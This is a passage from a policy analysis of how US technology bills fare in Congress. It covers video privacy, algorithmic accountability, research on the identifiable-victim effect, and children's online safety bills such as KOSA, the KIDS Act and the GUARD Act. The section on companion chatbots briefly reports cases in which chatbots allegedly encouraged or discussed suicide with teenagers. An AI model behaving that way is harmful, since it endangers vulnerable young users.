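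Al McCandless, a California Republican, introduced a House bill less than four weeks after the article appeared. In May 1988 two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the version that became the Video Privacy Protection Act. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on October 5, and the Senate passed it without objection on October 14. The House passed it by voice vote five days later, as the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Video Privacy Protection Bill* reported. President Reagan signed it on November 5, a little over 13 months after the leak.

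Bork was an identifiable victim, but sympathy for him probably doesn't explain the vote. The Senate had rejected his nomination after a bitter fight, and Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who led the Senate bill, had voted against him. The leak also did Bork little damage. Janlori Goldman of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) testified that he had joked about the world learning that he watched dull movies.

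Senators worried that the same thing could happen to them. In the Congressional Record's *Personal Privacy with Respect to Videotapes, Audiovisual Materials, and Library Materials* (1988), Leahy tells the Senate that it was no one's business what "Judge Bork, Pat Leahy or anyone else" watched at home. *Video Privacy Protection Act*, a history of the law by the privacy group EPIC, similarly suggests that the newspaper probably meant to embarrass Bork but did more to scare Congress. The committee's report mentions another case that could have done more harm, in which a lawyer in a custody dispute asked for the husband's rental records, hoping to show that he was an unfit father. But the report names the Bork article as what prompted the bill.

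The sponsors also made the harm concrete by keeping the bill narrow. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, argued that privacy was not a generalized right and that legislatures had to give it specific meaning. The bill made a video store liable for knowingly disclosing which films a customer had rented or bought, with exceptions such as court orders and the customer's written consent. A customer could sue for at least $2,500. The store was liable but the newspaper was not, although both had a part in the leak. Penalizing the newspaper would have raised First Amendment problems.

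The sponsors had also wanted to protect library records, reasoning that what people read is closely tied to what they watch. The committee dropped that part because its members could not agree on how it should apply to law enforcement. The final law therefore covered the kind of record that had just leaked, but not library records.

Other factors besides Bork's case helped the bill. Leahy had worked on the text with video retailers, direct marketers, the FBI and the ACLU, so he had already heard from most of the groups that might have objected. Since 1970, Congress had also passed privacy laws for particular kinds of records, including bank records in 1978 and cable viewing records in 1984. The leak gave it a reason to do the same for video rentals.

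### Bias that no single applicant can prove

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make companies assess the effects of automated systems they use to make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home, a loan or a place at school. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, both Democrats, lead the bill. EPIC (2025) has supported it since it was first introduced in 2019. The sponsors have reintroduced it in every Congress since, and it has never had a floor vote. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the latest House version has not moved since it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2025. The Senate version has been in the Commerce Committee since June 2025.

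Software can make biased decisions, but it is hard to connect them to a particular victim. Suppose a screening program rejects 500 of every 1,000 qualified men who apply for a job and 600 of every 1,000 equally qualified women. About 100 of the women lost their chance because of the bias, but all 600 received the same rejection, and none can show that she is one of the 100. The harm is visible only when someone compares the two groups, which an applicant usually can't do. A committee could invite one of the 600 to testify, but a hostile member could fairly ask how she knew that bias was the reason she was rejected.

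The bill's text has the same difficulty. The Senate version of U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) would direct the Federal Trade Commission to require "impact assessments of automated decision systems". The main duty would therefore be to look for harm, whereas the video law forbade a specific disclosure. It is also unclear whom to blame for a biased system, since the bias may come from the developer, the company using the system or the records of past decisions it was trained on.

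In her statement introducing the bill, Clarke criticized corporations that "choose to offload the final decision to AI systems" (Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke, 2025). This makes the harm seem closer to a deliberate corporate choice than a mechanical failure. But she described the people affected as "countless", which doesn't identify anyone who could testify.

Some faulty algorithms have caused concrete harm to identifiable people. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. His case is a more natural argument for a bill on how police use such software than for one that makes banks and employers study their own systems.

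The bill's failure has other possible causes. All 31 of its House sponsors and all eight of its Senate sponsors are Democrats, in a Congress that Republicans control, and it would impose work on companies in many industries. Democrats also didn't bring the bill to a vote when they held the House from 2019 to 2022, and both chambers for the last two of those years, so party control can't be the whole explanation. The diffuse harm probably made the bill a low priority even for Democrats, but we can't tell from one bill with this many disadvantages how much each one mattered.

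### Do people do more for a named victim?

Experiments on charitable giving are the main source of the belief that one person's story will move people when statistics do not. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports some of the best-known ones. In its first experiment, 121 people at a Pennsylvania university were each paid $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then given a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave statistics on food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. Readers of the first letter gave an average of $2.83, and readers of the second $1.17.

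Those averages come from half of the participants. The other half first read a short note explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Their average gift was $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical victims. The note reduced gifts to Rokia without increasing gifts to the statistical victims.

In another of their experiments, with 159 people, some letters contained both Rokia's story and the statistics. People gave an average of $2.38 after reading the story alone, $1.14 after the statistics alone and $1.43 after both. Taken at face value, this is some evidence against the idea that a victim's testimony sways a legislature, because legislators usually hear the testimony and see the national figures. They are also supposed to deliberate, and deliberation weakened the story's effect in these experiments.

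Later research suggests there may not be much of an effect to weaken. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying the victim and people's willingness to help, which means identification accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly under conditions that technology bills seldom meet, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the problem, or asked for money.

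Maier, Wong and Feldman then repeated the Rokia experiment, registering their analysis plan in advance. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online registry of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving (95% confidence interval 0.0% to 0.3%), compared with about 6% in the original experiment. Maier and colleagues also reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's set of studies, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the average correlation fell from .05 to .002.

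Other recent findings are mostly similar. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with 7,996 participants in all. Identifying the victim changed how people felt but not how much they gave. *The elusive power of the individual victim* compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference. Its outcomes included support for policies, which brings it closer to lawmaking.

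Some evidence points the other way. *Helping one or helping many?*, a review of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people tend to help less as the number of victims grows. But this finding is about how many victims there are, not whether anyone knows who they are, so it could be true even if naming a victim makes no difference.

These results weaken the usual explanation of why a named victim helps a bill, but they don't show that victims have no effect on legislation. The donors in these experiments read an appeal, decided how much of $5 to give away, and never met the victim. Even if legislators feel no more for one person than for a thousand, a victim who comes to the Capitol can get a bill into the news, secure meetings that a lobbyist might not, and make it uncomfortable for a committee chair to ignore the bill.

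### Experiments on legislators

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, ran the most relevant experiment on lawmakers. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Each message told a story about AI, offered expert information or, as a control, described the think tank. Each also framed AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then counted who clicked the links and who registered for or attended a webinar for legislators.

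Schiff and Schiff (2023) reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that stories were as effective as expertise, even on such a technical subject. Legislators engaged as much with ethical messages as with economic ones, whatever their party. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and resources.

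The study's design cannot show that a human victim caused the 34% increase. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, Robert Williams's arrest and the growing competition between the United States and China, and only the first has a victim. The control message had background on the think tank in place of a story or expert information, so part of the increase may come from offering legislators more substance. Comparing stories with expert information is a fairer test of storytelling, and the two performed about equally. The study also measured whether legislators clicked on a link or attended a webinar, which is weak evidence of how they would vote on a bill.

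Five randomized trials on a different subject suggest that it matters who tells the story. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes how Penn State researchers emailed fact sheets on drug and alcohol use to state and federal policymakers who had already taken an interest in the problem. Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. In the first two trials, policymakers clicked on the fact sheet more often when senders described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. In later trials, the email told someone else's story, and policymakers opened it, replied to it and clicked on the fact sheet less often. Elizabeth Long, who led the research, thought policymakers might find such stories inauthentic.

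If the same holds for hearings, a victim who testifies in person may help a bill more than a lobbyist who describes a victim. But personal stories don't always help. In a preregistered trial in Canada's Northwest Territories, researchers added personal stories to some invitations to a briefing on how policies affect men and women differently. *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* reports that people who received the plain invitation were more likely to attend. Severe flooding kept some elected officials away during the study, which may account for part of that result. The researchers also noted that few earlier studies favoring personal stories had preregistered their hypotheses.

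### Scoring a bill before the outcome is known

A forecaster should give more weight to a concrete harm than to an identifiable victim. The evidence that concreteness matters is not strong, since it comes from a few cases and from the practical demands of drafting. But the evidence that one person's story changes votes is weaker, and the TRACED Act passed without such a story.

Hindsight is the main danger in scoring either feature. After a bill passes, its victims become better known and its harm seems more obvious than it did at the time. A scorer should therefore use only the testimony, court records and news reports available by a cut-off date before the first committee vote. The sample should also include bills that failed with little publicity. For example, grieving mothers supported California's fentanyl bill, but it never got out of committee.

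The table sets out six questions and answers them for the three bills, counting each yes as one point.

| Question | TRACED Act | Video Privacy Protection Act | Algorithmic Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the harm already happened, in documented cases? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do most legislators blame the same actor? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the main provision name the harmful act? | Yes | Yes | No |
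| **Concrete harm** | **3** | **3** | **1** |
| Do people associate the harm with a named person? | No | Yes | No |
| Has that person or a close relative described it to legislators? | No | No | No |
| Would the bill have prevented or remedied that person's harm? | No | Yes | No |
| **Identifiable victim** | **0** | **2** | **0** |

The Video Privacy Protection Act loses a point because the Senate committee's report cites no testimony from Bork about the leak. The last question is included because campaigners often present a moving case that their bill would not have changed. If there is no named person, the answer to this question is no.

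These scores fit the outcomes, but that doesn't test the method, because the outcomes were known before the scoring. The two deepfake bills would both score six out of six, yet only one has become law, so a high score does not reliably predict passage. A low score for concreteness is more informative, because it indicates that the drafter will struggle to say what the bill forbids and that opponents will have respectable reasons to vote no.

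It is also worth recording separately whether legislators can easily imagine the harm happening to them. They could easily imagine getting scam calls or having their rental records leaked, and this may have helped those two bills more than any victim did. Two cases are too few to justify adding the question to the score.

A harm that has not yet occurred gets a no on the first question, even if experts predict it and however serious it would be. A smaller event of the same kind can justify a yes if investigators have established its cause. Since a focusing event can change that answer in a day, the scorer should record the date of each answer and the evidence for it.

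## How to judge what child protection adds

The teenagers who campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act were identifiable victims, but they were also children, which may separately help a bill because few legislators want to explain a vote against protecting children. But the Kids Online Safety Act, the best-known children's bill of recent years, passed the Senate 91 to 3 and has still not become law.

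### Which groups lawmakers help and which they punish

The political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram offered an explanation for such cases in *Social Construction of Target Populations* (1993). A target population is the group a law helps or burdens, as lawmakers and the public perceive it. Schneider and Ingram sorted these groups by their political power and by whether the public thinks well of them.

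| Group | Power | Public image | Examples | What lawmakers tend to give them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | Strong | Good | Veterans, the elderly, small businesses | Generous benefits and few burdens |
| Contenders | Strong | Poor | The rich, big unions | Benefits that few people notice, and burdens that look tougher than they are |
| Dependents | Weak | Good | Children, mothers, disabled people | Sympathy, with benefits that are often small or hard to obtain |
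| Deviants | Weak | Poor | Criminals, drug users | Punishment and few benefits |

The theory assumes that officials want approval and fear retaliation. Helping veterans wins approval from veterans and from everyone who thinks they deserve help. Punishing criminals is also popular, and criminals have little power to retaliate at the next election. Showing concern for children wins approval too, and because children can't vote or donate, an official risks little if the help turns out to be inadequate. Contenders are harder to deal with because the public likes to see them restrained, but they can afford lobbyists and lawsuits.

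Large technology companies now look like contenders. If so, a bill that protects children by punishing people who abuse them is likely to pass more easily than one that makes companies redesign their products, and a redesign bill that does pass is likely to be weaker than its title suggests.

This theory is easy to fit to a vote that has already happened. A social media company looks like a contender in opinion polls, but a legislator who thinks of it as a major employer may treat it as advantaged. The theory also concerns who gets benefits and burdens, so applying it to vote margins goes somewhat beyond its subject. The fairest test is to compare bills that protect the same children but put the burden on different people.

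### What Congress passed in the 1990s

In 1995 James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, proposed the Communications Decency Act. The act would make it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" material to minors online, or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. The Senate added the proposal to a telecommunications bill by 84 votes to 16. In February 1996 the House passed the final bill by 414 to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5.

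Those last totals meet the 90% test, but members were voting on new rules for the whole telephone, cable and broadcasting industry. The 84 to 16 vote is a better measure of support for Exon's proposal, and it falls short of 90%.

The ACLU sued, and in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the main provisions in *Reno v. ACLU*. Seven justices joined the majority opinion, and the other two would have upheld only part of the law. The Court accepted that the government has a strong interest in protecting children, but held that this did not justify suppressing so much speech that adults had a right to exchange. Someone posting on an open website usually could not tell whether a reader was an adult, so the only safe course was to post nothing indecent.

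The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 did better. An FTC survey that year found that 89% of children's websites collected personal information and that fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. In July, Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a bill to require parental consent before websites collect personal information from children under 13. It became law in October as part of a huge spending bill that passed the House by 333 to 95 and the Senate by 65 to 29. These totals are even weaker evidence of support for the children's measure, since many members were voting on the spending.

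The same spending bill contained a second children's law, the Child Online Protection Act. This narrower replacement for Exon's law made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors sexual material that was harmful to them. Courts blocked it before it took effect, and in 2009 the Supreme Court declined to revive it. COPPA, which Congress enacted in the same vote and also to protect children from the internet, is still in force. It regulates the handling of data, whereas the Child Online Protection Act restricted speech.

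COPPA is partly a counterexample to the theory, because it imposed costs on companies. But the online industry was small in 1998, and the costs were modest. The law covers sites aimed at children and sites that actually know a user is under 13, so a general website could avoid most of the compliance work by telling younger children not to use it.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022. Its central provision would give platforms a duty of care to prevent certain harms to minors. The bill had 72 cosponsors when the Senate passed it on July 30, 2024. One supporter said in a speech that they expected it to become law that autumn (Congressional Record, 2024).

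Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, was one of the three senators who voted no. His speech appears in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), named after the unrelated bill that senators used to carry KOSA. Paul did not doubt that the sponsors wanted to protect children, but he thought an "unprecedented duty of care" would have unintended consequences. A House committee approved an amended version that September, and the bill then lapsed.

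Blumenthal and Blackburn reintroduced KOSA in May 2025 with more than 75 cosponsors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). House Republicans wrote narrower bills. At a subcommittee hearing, they defended these as a "durable" approach that would survive a First Amendment challenge, while Democrats called them weak, Mollenkamp reported in *House online safety bills take narrower approach than Senate*.

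The House Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 measures into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it on a party-line vote in March 2026. In June the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, reached a deal that added privacy protections for minors and let states pass stricter laws. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the House passed the revised bill on June 29 by 267 to 117, under suspension of the rules.

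The kids' safety package received 69.5% of the votes cast in the House. It needed 256 votes to reach two-thirds, so it would have failed if 12 supporters had switched sides. That is close for a suspension vote, although Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026) described the House as passing it "overwhelmingly".

The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version of KOSA by voice vote on August 5 and kept the duty of care. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, had told bereaved parents at a rally in May that the bill would become law by year's end, according to SAVE's *Senate Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz Promises to Pass the Kids Online* (2026). Three weeks after the committee vote, Meta agreed to a settlement with 47 states that could cost it up to $18 billion and would require new limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond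 Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) noted that the Senate had not scheduled a floor vote on KOSA.

Campaigners were still pressing for that vote as of October 1 (Hagen, 2026, *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*). By early December neither chamber appeared to have voted on the other's bill.

COPPA 2.0, a separate bill to extend COPPA's protections to teenagers, has followed a similar path. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on March 5, 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The House put its own version into the KIDS Act instead of passing the Senate's.

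### What the House and Senate disagree about

The House and Senate bills both contain something named the Kids Online Safety Act, which makes the dispute look smaller than it is.

| | Senate bill (KOSA) | House bill (KIDS Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Use reasonable care in designing the service, to reduce listed harms | Adopt and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on listed harms |
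| Harms on the list | Include eating disorders, depression, anxiety, compulsive use, substance abuse and sexual abuse | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices |
| Other contents | Safer default settings, and controls over autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendations | Privacy rules, limits on private messaging, chatbot safeguards, and age checks for pornography sites |
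| Latest vote | Committee voice vote, August 5, 2026 | House, 267–117, June 29, 2026 |

Suppose a video app detects that a 14-year-old keeps watching videos about dieting, and recommends more and more extreme ones. The Senate bill includes eating disorders in its list of harms, so a regulator could ask whether the company took reasonable care when it designed its recommendations. The House bill would require the company to have reasonable policies on the harms it lists, but eating disorders are not among them. If a drug dealer used the same app to offer the child pills, both bills would apply.

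The House bill would address addictive design by requiring platforms to offer controls that limit features encouraging compulsive use. This leaves much of the responsibility with families, who have to find and use the controls, while the Senate bill would hold the company responsible for the design itself.

The chambers also disagree about lawsuits. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that companies would use the House bill to get parents' cases dismissed. Her example, in the committee's *Virtual Presser on Kids Online Safety* (2026), was a California jury's finding that Meta and YouTube were negligent for designing addictive features. Pallone replied that the KIDS Act was "a floor, not the ceiling" and was explicitly meant to let states impose their own duty of care. Courts would have to decide which reading was right.

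Guthrie, Pallone and several prominent House Democrats backed the House's KIDS Act, as did 15 children's and medical groups. Cruz, Cantwell and the best-known groups of bereaved parents support the Senate's KOSA, which about three-quarters of senators have cosponsored. Technology companies liked neither bill but seemed to prefer the House's. An industry source told Roll Call that companies were more familiar with the "reasonable" standard than with a duty of care (*Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026).

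### Why the shared aim was not enough

Voting against the only bill to protect children looks like indifference to them, but when there are two such bills, a legislator can reject either and still claim to be protecting children. The *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, dismissed the act as a "pale imitation" of accountability. The two senators could do so without any risk of seeming to side with the companies.

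The parents' opposition made this easier, because in this case identifiable victims gave House members a respectable reason to vote no. Three days before the House vote, four bereaved families joined Cantwell and Blumenthal to speak against the KIDS Act. Kristin Bride, whose 16-year-old son Carson killed himself after classmates bullied him through an anonymous app, said that such a bill was "worse than having no bill at all". Tricia Maciejewski's son Levi died at 13, a few weeks after the Senate's 2024 vote, when a blackmailer he had met on Instagram threatened to share compromising photos of him. Maciejewski feared that a law without a duty of care would only make parents think their children were safer.

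Some House Democrats thought an imperfect law was better than none. Bill Foster of Illinois told Politico that members have to vote for imperfect things all the time, and Ted Lieu of California noted that his party was not in the majority. Senators had less reason to settle because they had already passed the stronger text almost unanimously. That vote may have made compromise harder by convincing the sponsors that they didn't need to give up the duty of care.

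Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez voted against the KIDS Act partly because New York's attorney general and 44 other attorneys general had warned that it could stop states from enforcing stronger protections. But they sent that warning in May, before Guthrie and Pallone changed the provision on state laws. Either the change did not reassure her, or she had too little time to absorb it. Cantwell also complained about the timing, since the House voted about a week after the deal became public.

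Blackburn was also negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine KOSA with limits on state AI laws. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported resistance from lawmakers, advocates and some administration officials. Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) reported that Meta, which had helped defeat KOSA in 2024, dropped its opposition in 2026 as part of such a deal.

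It is hard to tell how much of the House's resistance to the duty of care came from lobbying and how much from constitutional doubts. House Republicans dropped the provision that companies most disliked, as the theory of target populations would predict. But that provision was also the most likely to be challenged in court, so even a legislator with no interest in pleasing Meta could have dropped it.

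### Free speech, privacy and age checks

Critics of KOSA argue that a duty to prevent harms such as depression or eating disorders amounts to requiring platforms to remove speech. A platform can't easily tell which video will harm which child, so it would take down or hide anything that might get it sued, including helpful material. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute said in Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026) that the bill would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors. Some LGBTQ+ advocates fear that young people could lose access to services they need, though others dropped their opposition after the sponsors revised the bill. The ACLU compares such proposals to earlier efforts to protect the young from jazz, comic books and rock music.

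According to CT Mirror (2026), Blumenthal replies that KOSA is "content neutral" because it regulates design, and that it would not let the FTC or state attorneys general sue over content. His reply is a good answer for autoplay or late-night notifications, which work the same way whatever a child is watching. It is less convincing for recommendations, since the harm depends on what the system recommends. The parents' testimony shows how hard it is to separate design from content. Lori Schott, whose daughter Annalee killed herself at 18, blamed systems designed to keep Annalee watching, but also described particular videos about suicide and self-hatred.

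Removing the duty of care did not satisfy these critics. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression also objected to the House bill, arguing that the government may punish people who misuse a means of communication but may not redesign it. Courts have often struck down state laws of this kind, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026). *Reno v. ACLU* showed that a good aim won't save a law that restricts too much speech. But the law in that case, the Communications Decency Act, punished people for what they posted, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Congress may regulate the design of a feed.

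Privacy critics object that a platform can't treat children differently without finding out which users are children. Supporters of KOSA point out that it does not require age verification, and the House version includes a disclaimer saying so. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, answered in an article reposted by Techdirt that the rest of the House bill makes the disclaimer meaningless. In his view, a company that may be liable for what happens to a teenager has a strong reason to check everyone's age, probably with identity documents or facial scans. The Center for Democracy and Technology would rather have Congress limit how much data companies collect from anyone.

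The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has proposed a way around this problem. Parents would mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that services would then not need to collect identity documents. But the mark would be optional, so it wouldn't protect a child whose parents didn't use it.

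The Senate Commerce Committee's votes on August 5 suggest that mandatory age checks can make a child protection bill partisan. According to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, members approved KOSA, two chatbot bills and a bill to study AI toys by voice vote. They split 15 to 13 along party lines on the SCREEN Act, which would make pornography websites verify users' ages, and will have to vote again because too few members were present. Cruz noted that the Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas law in 2025, so the bill was not obviously unconstitutional. Democrats may have had other reasons to oppose it, but child protection alone didn't produce agreement, even in a committee that had just approved four other children's bills.

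### Companion chatbots

The GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley leads in the Senate, would ban companies from offering anyone under 18 an AI companion, meaning a chatbot that simulates friendship or another emotional relationship. It would also require age verification. Chatbots would have to tell users of every age that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves.

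The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves after using chatbots watched the vote, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* describes two of the cases senators had in mind. Sewell Setzer, 14, killed himself in 2024 after a chatbot he talked to for hours a day told him to "come home". Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents say ChatGPT had discussed methods with him.

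The theory of target populations suggests why this bill united the committee more easily than a general duty of care might have. The bill bans one product for one group. It also treats a company whose chatbot solicits a child much as the law treats a person who does so, which moves the company from the theory's "contenders" to its "deviants".

The EFF and others objected that the bill's definition of a chatbot covers any system whose answers are not "fully predetermined" by its developer. They expect companies facing large fines to block minors from homework helpers and search engines as well as companion chatbots. Adults would also have to prove their age. Hawley answered that the bill was "very modest", that he could have gone much further, and that companies could still offer chatbots suited to children, as Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

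Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version of the GUARD Act on the day of the committee vote. Foushee said she wanted the bill to avoid the fate of KOSA, but there are already competing bills. Cruz's CHATBOT Act, one of the bills his committee approved in August, would let teenagers use chatbots with a parent's consent and supervision. The KIDS Act would mainly require new parental controls and disclosure that chatbots are not human. Congress therefore has at least three bills responding to the same deaths, two of them from different Senate committees. The GUARD Act does not appear to have had a floor vote in either chamber.

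### How much credit to give a children's bill

| Bill | Best result on its own | Did both chambers pass the same text? | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act | Senate, 84–16, as an amendment | Yes, in a telecommunications bill | Main provisions struck down in 1997 |
| COPPA | None in a floor vote | Yes, in a spending bill | In force |
| KOSA, 2024 | Senate, 91–3 | No | Lapsed |
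| COPPA 2.0, 2026 | Senate, unanimous consent | No | Stalled in the House |
| KIDS Act | House, 267–117 | No | Stalled in the Senate |
| KOSA, 2026 | Committee voice vote | No | Awaiting a Senate vote |
| GUARD Act | Committee, 22–0 | No | Awaiting a Senate vote |

Child protection seems to help most in committee and in the first chamber to vote. On the day the Senate Commerce Committee approved four children's bills, it postponed a broader AI bill. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would protect people of every age, has never reached a floor vote. These comparisons are rough, because the broader bills would also affect more companies and raise more disputes. Lopsided votes are also normal for bills that leaders bring up, so some of these measures would probably have done well even if they hadn't focused on children.

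Child protection no longer reliably helps a bill pass once the House and Senate have to agree on who will bear the burden of it. None of the five bills from 2024 and 2026 has passed both chambers, and the two laws from the 1990s passed as small parts of bills that Congress wanted for other reasons. A children's bill can also pass on its own. FOSTA did in 2018, although it exposed websites to liability for sex trafficking. So did the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose removal requirement the main platforms accepted.

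A forecaster should therefore raise the odds that a children's bill will clear a committee or its first chamber, but raise the odds of enactment by less. Before raising the odds of enactment, the forecaster should check whether the second chamber has a rival bill, whether the leading parents' groups support this particular text, and whether its main burden falls on people who abuse children or on companies that would have to redesign their products. KOSA would have done badly on the first and third checks even on the day it passed the Senate.

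## How to judge where industry stands

Industry is aligned on a bill when the main regulated companies support it or have stopped opposing it. Most of the large platforms endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, while Meta helped defeat the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024. These cases suggest that industry alignment is a good sign for a bill, but companies sometimes endorse a bill because they expect it to pass anyway or because they have already weakened it.

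### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a proposal depend on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he developed the idea most fully in the conclusion to a 1980 book for which his students studied federal agencies. The table gives an example of each kind of politics, taken from Stanford's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

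| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (river and harbor projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million a year each and save 100 million people $10 a year each. The public would gain twice what the companies lost, but each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while few people would call a legislator over $10. Most safety rules distribute costs and benefits in roughly this way, so Wilson's scheme predicts organized resistance and little organized support. Such a rule usually passes only if someone rouses the public, often by exposing a scandal, and puts the companies on the defensive. Wilson called these people entrepreneurs,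 and they can be legislators, journalists or campaigners.

The scheme is useful for sorting cases, but it is not a tested law. DeLong notes in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book, that Wilson admitted having no particular method for choosing the agencies. Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson was classifying changes in policy, so much also depends on what a bill would add to existing practice. A rule that sounds demanding can cost a company almost nothing if the company already does what the rule requires.

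### Why companies stop resisting

Complying with the TAKE IT DOWN Act was probably cheap for the largest platforms, since they already had ways to report intimate images. When a bill costs the main companies this little, they can support it early and gain some goodwill.

A company may also support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 25% for a startup with $20 million. The burden may also fall on a line of business that the company isn't in.

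Differences like these can split an industry. A trade association struggles to oppose a bill that some of its members want, and legislators can answer the companies that object by pointing to those that don't. For example, some platforms endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act while Meta worked against it. Campaigners can try to create such splits by recruiting companies that would gain from a bill. This is an obvious way to turn one of Wilson's four kinds of politics into another, which a teaching chapter from Princeton gives advice on doing.

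Finally, a company may stop opposing a bill because opposition makes it look complicit in the harm or uses up goodwill it needs for other fights. Such a company still dislikes the bill and is likely to resume the fight when an agency writes the detailed rules or a court interprets them, so its support is less reliable than that of a company that finds the bill cheap to comply with.

### How FOSTA won over the large platforms

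Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what their users post. It survived when the Supreme Court struck down the act's indecency provisions in 1997. Twenty years later, its best-known beneficiary was Backpage, a classified advertising site that made $135 million in 2014, mostly from ads for commercial sex. Zeng, Smith and Danaher write in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* that nearly three-quarters of the public's reports of child sex trafficking to a national clearinghouse concerned Backpage ads, but that courts consistently ruled that Section 230 protected the site when victims sued.

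A Senate subcommittee obtained a million pages of Backpage's documents. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, told the Senate they showed that the company had removed words such as "cheerleader" from ads that appeared to offer children, and then run the ads anyway (*Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017*, Congressional Record, 2018). In August 2017, Portman and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to let victims and state officials take such websites to court.

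The Internet Association, a trade group that represented Google, Facebook and about 40 other companies, opposed the bill immediately. Its *Statement On The Introduction Of The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act of 2017* called the bill "overly broad" and predicted frivolous lawsuits against legitimate companies. Congressional aides told the New York Times that they had invited the companies to comment before introducing the bill, but the companies had declined.

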